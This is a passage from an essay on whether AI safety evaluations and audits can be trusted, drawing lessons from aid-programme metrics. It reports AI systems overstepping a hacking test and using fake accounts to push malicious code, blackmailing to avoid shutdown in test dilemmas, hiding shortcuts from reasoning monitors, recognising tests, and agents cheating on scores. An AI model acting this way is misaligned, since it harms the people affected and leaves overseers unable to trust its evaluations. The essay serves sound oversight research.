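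Three laws now require parts of this process. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
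|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes the safety framework | The company, within the Code's requirements | The company | The company |
| Outside testing | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | The company must disclose how far it used outsiders | Similar to California |
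| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European rules limit companies' discretion the most. Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Google's report covers all four. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and the office can demand information and test models itself. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It can also skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified testers and found none.

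SB 53 leaves more to the company. It requires a framework that explains how the developer sets thresholds and assesses catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set the thresholds itself. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for making false statements or breaking its own framework. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

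New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the ban was dropped. None of the three sets of rules now specifies a test score at which a company must keep a model off the market.

The laws still add a penalty that voluntary frameworks lacked, since a company that promises a test and skips it can now be fined as well as embarrassed. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to write modest rules for themselves. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this in its "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. According to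 Mowshowitz, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

A company might reasonably keep its legal duties separate from its broader ambitions, particularly if it expects to revise the ambitions often, so having two documents doesn't prove that the law lowered Anthropic's standards. But a regulator enforcing the compliance framework may have no power over stricter promises made elsewhere. The state laws also may not last in their present form. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of them.

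### Problems that tests have found

Evaluations would be of little use if companies ignored every bad result, but in several cases companies have responded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

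AISI was measuring hacking ability when it came across misbehaviour. That makes the finding more credible, since nobody had trained the model to look good on this measure. It also shows that a test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

Anthropic found its own break-ins in a similar way, by searching old records of hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. While collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

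Anthropic found the fourth incident before METR had examined those transcripts, because preparing for the outside review led it to look again. We can't tell how often this happens, but counting only the problems that reviewers find themselves would leave out this benefit of outside checks.

Companies also changed what they did. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Amodei says Anthropic put very strong biological safeguards on its models because trials of how much the models could help people had worrying results. He also counts the company's delay of Mythos among its costly safety decisions. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus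 4.

Amodei was defending his company when he gave these examples, and companies seldom publish enough to show what they would have done without a test. Still, slower training and blocked customers do hurt a company. Most of the documented changes concern safeguards, training or timing, so they are better evidence that tests can improve a release than that a bad result would stop one permanently.

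### Convenient tests and generous readings

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports give the best public view of how a company's evidence compares with its conclusions. The most relevant, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims.

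Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

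The doubt about detecting a higher risk matters most for anyone who relies on the tests. Suppose we begin 80% confident that the risk is low. Suppose also that a company's methods would produce a reassuring result 90% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. After a reassuring result, our confidence should be:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

The exercise has raised our confidence by only six percentage points. If the methods gave false reassurance just 5% of the time, our confidence would rise to about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why reviewers can accept a conclusion and still think the evidence for it is poor.

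Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on it too, when Anthropic's best models were far less capable. If models stop being limited in this way, the case for low risk will have to rest on the safeguards and alignment evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

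The clearest examples of weak evidence come from an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the case was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse response options, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made its case look slightly stronger, and had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

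METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field.

There is no evidence that Anthropic chose a staff survey to avoid an unwelcome answer, though a survey is more convenient than a long experiment, and one miscounted reply could easily be a slip. Good alternatives are also becoming scarce. According to a blog post on the later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability have "saturated", meaning models score so highly that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A company in that position has to build harder tests or rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for bias.

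The August report is also some evidence that companies don't just report whatever suits them. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of the systems meant to block dangerous requests. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet about the gap. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice it, and during that time its readers were misinformed about its safeguards.

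METR's reviews therefore show that Anthropic's evidence was weaker than its conclusions required, and that the company had plenty of opportunity to favour itself. They don't show that commercial pressure caused the weaknesses. They also don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, since it has published more of this reasoning for others to criticise. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

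METR is independent, but it depends on the companies for access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. In November METR had much more access, to data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

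Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, a sensible concern that is also commercially useful. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

### Models that learn the test

The evidence that models adapt to the test is more direct, because researchers have compared what a measure recorded with what the model did. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally spoiled this source of information.

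Google wanted to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the letter of a task without doing the work, but it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

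A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine before the mistake, and more than one in three afterwards. This shows that the measure became less accurate under pressure, even though no employee was dishonest. It doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is dangerous. Google found the problem, published it and gave it as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The finished model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

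According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Without a comparison like Google's, we can conclude only that the same distortion could have occurred there.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately tested a related danger. In 2025 the company found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They generated thousands of situations similar to the test, in which an AI could achieve its goal by acting unethically, and trained the model on examples of an AI declining to do so.

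The table shows how often the model misbehaved on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of declining the temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
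| A much smaller set of examples of advising users on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally successful on the test. But training on cases resembling the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The model trained to give advice did better on an older version of those audits, although its training data looked much less like the test and was only about one twenty-eighth the size.

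As with Gavi's vaccination figures, the targeted measure improved more than an independent one. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test can leave developers worse off, because the model is about as likely to misbehave as before but they have lost one way to notice.

The same problem appeared in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and its rate of blackmail on the test fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Other improvements in the later models may explain some of that difference, so the comparison is less clean than the experiment. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained in this way.

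The same work contains a strong argument for evaluations. The blackmail test exposed a gap in Anthropic's training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with little practice at acting independently. The company then changed its methods, and its later models behaved better on measures other than the original test. The test score was very useful until researchers trained on cases close to the test.

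Even if researchers keep the test out of the training data, its scores can still mislead them. If they try many sets of training data and keep the one with the best score, they will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck. The risk is smaller than when they train on the test directly, and a separate audit can help detect it. Cotra writes that companies report results on various tests of alignment, but she thinks outsiders usually can't tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

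### Models that recognise a test

A model can do misleadingly well on a test even if it hasn't practised on it. It may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave better than it would with real users, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a little like the announced visits to Ghana's district councils, which gave officials time to put their paperwork in order, except that the model has to infer that it is being tested.

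Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is:

(0.8 × 0%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2%

If the next model recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer would report a fourfold improvement, even though the new model would behave the same as the old one in real use.

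Nobody knows the true figures for any released model. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon discusses awareness and deliberate underperformance in its section on weapons. These documents acknowledge a possible distortion but don't establish how large it is.

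A bad test result could also exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although the organisations whose systems it entered were real.

AISI's hacking exercise shows how hard it can be to separate real improvement from awareness of being tested. Anthropic and AISI both studied the behaviour further and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or greater test awareness. Either would raise scores, but only better training would give us reason to expect better behaviour after release.

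## Does safety research drift toward problems that can be scored?

Scores can also influence which problems researchers choose. Natsios thought USAID neglected local institutions because it couldn't produce quick figures for them, and AI safety has a similar divide. A researcher can test in minutes how often a model agrees with a user's false belief, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a plan to control a far more capable model would succeed.

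### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, measured anything besides general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

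Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades a model's side of a conversation, had a 79% correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62%. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two "alignment" tests worked much like additional capability tests. A company could raise its score on either by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Aid evaluators make a similar mistake when they credit bonuses with a rise in clinic births that also happened in places without them.

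A safety benchmark that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, because random numbers would also have one. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were also easy to criticize, as both mostly measure how much people like a model's answers. But Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and intuition didn't reliably predict which ones.

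Later criticism covers more than the link with ability. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and social shortcomings, as well as problems with what can be concluded from the results. Their recommendations include mapping what benchmarks can and cannot measure. Without such a map, a company that passed all 210 might look thoroughly tested even if no benchmark covered its main danger.

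### Ten failures with a score

Two projects from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, both published in August 2026, suggest how much a score matters to automated research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small, publicly available models. The failures included deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. It could also see what the other four had tried.

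Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much a method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, then combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 40%, but its geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by neglecting any benchmark. The formula didn't account for behaviour that no benchmark covered, though a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

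The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. The top method for each also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the best methods improved almost all the results in separate automated audits. Anthropic had much worse results when it trained Claude on close copies of a test and saw no improvement in its audits. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because methods that agents developed against only one didn't generalise.

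Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the agents' advantage may have come less from better first ideas than from using scores to improve their attempts.

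That kind of work is now cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus computing for training, while an idea that takes a researcher eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

In a further test, an agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The agent had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks. The project's earlier title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and limiting the claim to "well-characterized"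 failures made it more accurate.

### Ninety-two choices between research proposals

The other project, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether AI models could judge which safety research was worth doing. They used Claude to write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people reading each one. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

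No benchmark could supply the right answers, so Baig and colleagues used the researchers' preferences. The table shows how often those matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, if the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
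| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% (estimated) |
| The best AI model, on the same 92 pairs | 60% |

The final test includes only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. So the 77% is the rate at which researchers agree about fairly clear cases. They hardly agreed at all about proposals in general. Their agreement also doesn't prove they were right, since ten people from similar programmes may share blind spots.

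The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, but this may have been luck. Nineteen models took the test, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one would reach 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability.

The judge was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same version of the test, it got only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question right. The instructions asked judges not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. Checking whether a proposal answers its question is easier than judging whether the research would be useful.

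In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers objected that the researchers could talk to a colleague while the models worked alone. One reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the test's creators agreed it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish any of the other 18 models from guessing, though these included some of the most capable models then available. If this kind of judgement came automatically with general ability, those models should have done better. By Ren and colleagues' standard, TASTE probably correlates only weakly with capability. That makes it hard to use for safetywashing, though a test that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly.

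Models do much better at research when there is a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with about 43% of the computing they had needed, even though Sherburn compared it with the best human attempt at each problem. The margin of error is wide, but the whole range favours the model. TasteVal and TASTE differ in many other ways, so the score may not explain all of the difference in results.

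Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, also found that models are weak at choosing research. They gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test covers research in general, and it rewards agreement with the field, so if a field moved toward problems that are easy to score, a model that followed it would do well.

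### Will cheap progress attract people or free them?

Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers, and agents make each person working on scorable problems ten times as productive. Suppose also that safety depends on whichever kind of work, scorable or unscorable, is further behind. In this hypothetical case, the lab's response to the agents matters more than the agents themselves.

| Researchers on scorable and unscored problems | Scorable progress | Unscored progress | Progress on safety |
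|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5, without agents | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 5, with agents | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 and 1, with agents | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 9, with agents | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A manager who judged researchers by their measurable results would choose the third row, because an hour spent directing agents produces far more of them, while one who cared about the final column would choose the last row. If the two kinds of work could replace each other, the third row would be best by both measures, so the argument that the drift is harmful depends on the unscored problems being necessary.

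Chen and colleagues recognise the danger. If a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark, they write, agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". Other failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, so researchers can't test hundreds of fixes in half-hour runs. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict new failures and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a realistic test, both of which would make more problems scorable.

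Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that relying on automated research as proof of safety could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", convincing researchers that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader compared this to aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Some planes flew into the ground although the autopilots met their specifications, and engineers needed outside specialists in human behaviour to explain how pilots misunderstood the automation. More testing against the same specifications wouldn't have found the problem.

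A hopeful possibility is that agents could take over well-specified problems, freeing people to work on questions that agents can't score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has many more promising directions than researchers, so time spent on a well-specified problem is time taken from another. Their agents worked on training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. On one dataset, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the gap between a basic method and training on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

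Automated work on scorable problems could also help more directly with problems that are hard to score. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve ways of evaluating work that humans find hard to judge, such as methods for supervising a more capable model. But the agents also create new work for people, who have to inspect what the agents did and decide whether the results are useful. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated research projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, stresses the need for tools to do this. The inspection may be as hard to score as the research it replaces.

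### What labs and funders have chosen

Chen and colleagues are the most direct example of a team choosing a problem because it had a score. They explain that alignment failures made a good testing ground partly because public benchmarks already existed. That was a sensible choice for an experiment on automation, and it doesn't mean that they or Anthropic abandoned other work. The same fellowship programme funded TASTE, which its creators built because so much safety research has no clear score.

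Funders have put money into measurement too. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for better tests of what AI models can do, with expected grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It thought the existing tests weren't good enough for the decisions that would depend on them. The call is evidence of demand for better tests, but not of money leaving other safety work. It looks more like paying for USAID's survey of farmers than like counting attendance at a training session.

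Some new safety work comes from outside the labs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) welcomed Sequent, an organisation that seeks greater confidence in alignment and wants to be independent enough to raise the alarm about the labs. Sequent may have less reason than a company to favour results that look good at a product launch, but it plans to rely on automation, which currently works best on problems that can be scored.

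These examples don't establish a trend. Natsios could at least point to health's growing share of the American aid budget, though that didn't prove measurement was the cause. A similar case about AI would need to show that scorable work had taken a growing share of safety staff or spending, and that people had moved to it because of the scores. The 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed show that researchers have put a lot of work into measurement, but not what share of their effort it took. For now, the drift is a prediction based on incentives. One of TASTE's creators makes part of the same prediction, expecting people to build benchmarks for easily checked research by default and models to become much better at that research.

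### The case for starting with measurable problems

A shift toward measurable problems, if it is happening, may be right for a young field. Researchers learn quickly when an experiment takes half an hour and can prove them wrong. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about which safety topics were distinct from general ability often failed when checked against the data. A field that worked only on problems it couldn't score could spend years on such arguments without finding out which were wrong.

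Researchers can also find ways to score problems that once seemed unscorable. The first judgements in TASTE were close to random, but by discarding most of the difficult cases, Baig and colleagues found a subset on which researchers agreed fairly well. A model that learned to pass the test would therefore have shown good judgement only where experts already felt sure.

The strength of this argument depends on whether skill at scorable research carries over to other research. The TASTE creator who expects rapid progress on easily checked research is unsure whether it will, and most models score near chance on TASTE, which gives little reason to assume that it will. If the skill doesn't carry over, labs will still need people to work on the unscored problems and will have to judge that work without a benchmark.

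## Which lessons from aid carry over to AI labs?

Aid agencies have long done work that is hard to measure, and they have tried several ways to limit the damage targets do. AI labs can use these methods only where their situation is similar enough.

No published work seems to compare the aid sector's metrics with AI labs' safety metrics in detail. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good efficiently, comes closest. It says that global health programmes routinely count clinic visits and vaccines, while individual donors often learn nothing about what their grants achieved. It cites research in which 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether work on AI governance achieved anything. But the post is about charities that try to influence AI, not AI companies, and argues that these charities measure too little.

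Other writers have drawn on different industries. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) draws lessons from the drug company AstraZeneca, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) cites a study of how English hospitals and other health services gamed their targets. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how evaluations lose their value once companies compete on the results, and argues that existing proposals for documentation and audits don't model this effect. Nobody has tested whether the remedies from aid work at an AI lab, so the lessons below are inferences.

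### How far the comparison holds

The people a bad measure would harm seldom control it. The public has no say in how a lab tests its models, just as a mother in a poor district has no say in how her government counts vaccinations. In both cases, the organisation under scrutiny supplies most of the data, and the final outcome is so slow or rare that everyone relies on earlier signs. Under much the same conditions, Gavi paid for millions more vaccinated children than household surveys could find, so we should expect similar weaknesses in a lab's own figures.

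If a clinic's bonus causes trouble, the donor who pays it can make it smaller. A regulator can't simply do the same with an AI lab's reward for a reassuring test result, because that reward is revenue from the product being tested.

Dijkstra concludes that payment by results is most appropriate where the donor and the recipient want different things, but she also expects more gaming there. An AI company shares some of the public's aims, since an accident would hurt it too, but it would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe and would keep most of the revenue from a launch. If Dijkstra is right, outside pressure should do more good at such a company than at a charity, but the company's figures should be less trustworthy. Clist and Dercon, however, consider it an open question whether incentives work better where aims differ a lot or only a little, because a recipient who nearly agrees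 with the donor may respond most readily to a small incentive.

Health researchers can also check their measures against thousands of births and deaths, but AI labs have no comparable record of catastrophes. Even if the risk of a catastrophe were 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of ten years passing without one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only very high risks, and the models at the end of it would be very different from those at the start.

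Models also adapt to tests more directly than people do. A nurse may learn what an inspector looks for, but training can change a model's behaviour on exactly the cases that earn a good score. Labs have one advantage over health ministries, because they can copy a model and train the copies in different ways. Google could compare what its model wrote with what the model did, and measure how far a training mistake had made the evidence less reliable.

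Finally, AI measures go out of date faster than many aid measures. The number of children vaccinated meant the same thing in 2006 as in 2026, but a test that could distinguish between two models last year may be too easy today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

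### Paying someone else to check

The Afghan health scheme was unusual in spending about 33 cents on checks for every dollar it paid in bonuses. Fan and McQueston wrote that the World Bank's experience suggested independent verification wasn't overly expensive. An immunisation programme in Colombia needed only selective audits because the country already kept good records. Clist and Dercon think checking is likely to cost little compared with rewarding the wrong work.

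Checking figures can also improve the work they measure. In Tanzania, district managers who verified clinics' figures began to visit more often, and the clinics ran out of medicines less often. But the managers also earned bonuses when the clinics did well, an arrangement that made them more helpful but less independent.

Verification in aid has worked worst when the checker relied for future work on someone who wanted good scores, as in Ghana, or checked a programme only against its own targets, as in Pakistan. An auditor at an AI lab could make the second mistake by confirming that the company ran its tests correctly without asking whether those tests would reveal the danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures.

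The price of an audit matters less to a large AI company than to a rural health programme. Delays, the risk of leaking trade secrets and the demands on the time of already scarce experts are likely to be bigger problems for the company.

### Plans for auditing AI companies

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit called AVERI in January 2026 to campaign for outside audits. Its message is that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

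Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, where outsiders see limited information and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The researchers recommend that the most advanced companies soon move to level 2, where auditors see more of the company's private information and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, but Brundage and colleagues want companies to start piloting both.

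For the next few years, a clean audit will mean only that qualified people found no serious problem in what they saw. A company determined to hide something might still succeed. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to a trial of such audits, and METR too has depended on the company for access.

The most detailed legal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would create two kinds of outside check. Members of both parties sponsored it in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

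| | Yearly audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who does it | A competent outside auditor | An organisation with a government licence |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
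| How often | Once a year | A report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The company, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy | The government and the company, at the same time |

The row on the main question matters most. Ghana's grant scheme checked whether councils had followed procedures, and its scores gave almost no information about services. A yearly audit could have the same weakness, since a company with a modest framework could comply with it perfectly. The continuing assessment addresses a harder question than compliance, but it covers only the largest companies.

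The bill lets a company pay its yearly auditor but forbids any payment that depends on the findings. This removes the crudest conflict of interest, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again, and that hope may have been enough to make Ghana's consultants lenient. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

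Licensed verifiers would also face the opposite pressure, to report too many problems. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Since a verifier would have much more to lose from missing one danger than from raising a false alarm, it might protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness. The company's managers would then have trouble telling which warnings mattered.

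Companies that break the rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. A company at the $5 billion threshold earns about $4.6 million a day, so a continuing violation could cost it 22% of its revenue each day. This is a much more serious penalty than a single fine under California's law, though it would matter less to companies well above the threshold.

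OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By 17 September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The minutes that officials in Ghana wrote after the event support the point about records. A lab could cheaply reduce this problem by recording its tests and decisions in time-stamped logs that staff can't alter afterwards.

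### A second source that the company doesn't control

Household surveys exposed Gavi's exaggerated figures because no government's payment depended on the surveys. The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, a health programme for the poorest districts of Central America and southern Mexico, built outside measurement into its contracts. The programme and each government paid half the cost, and a government that met its targets received a bonus of another 25%. Donors paid for surveys before and after the work, so the governments couldn't earn the bonus by reporting a better number.

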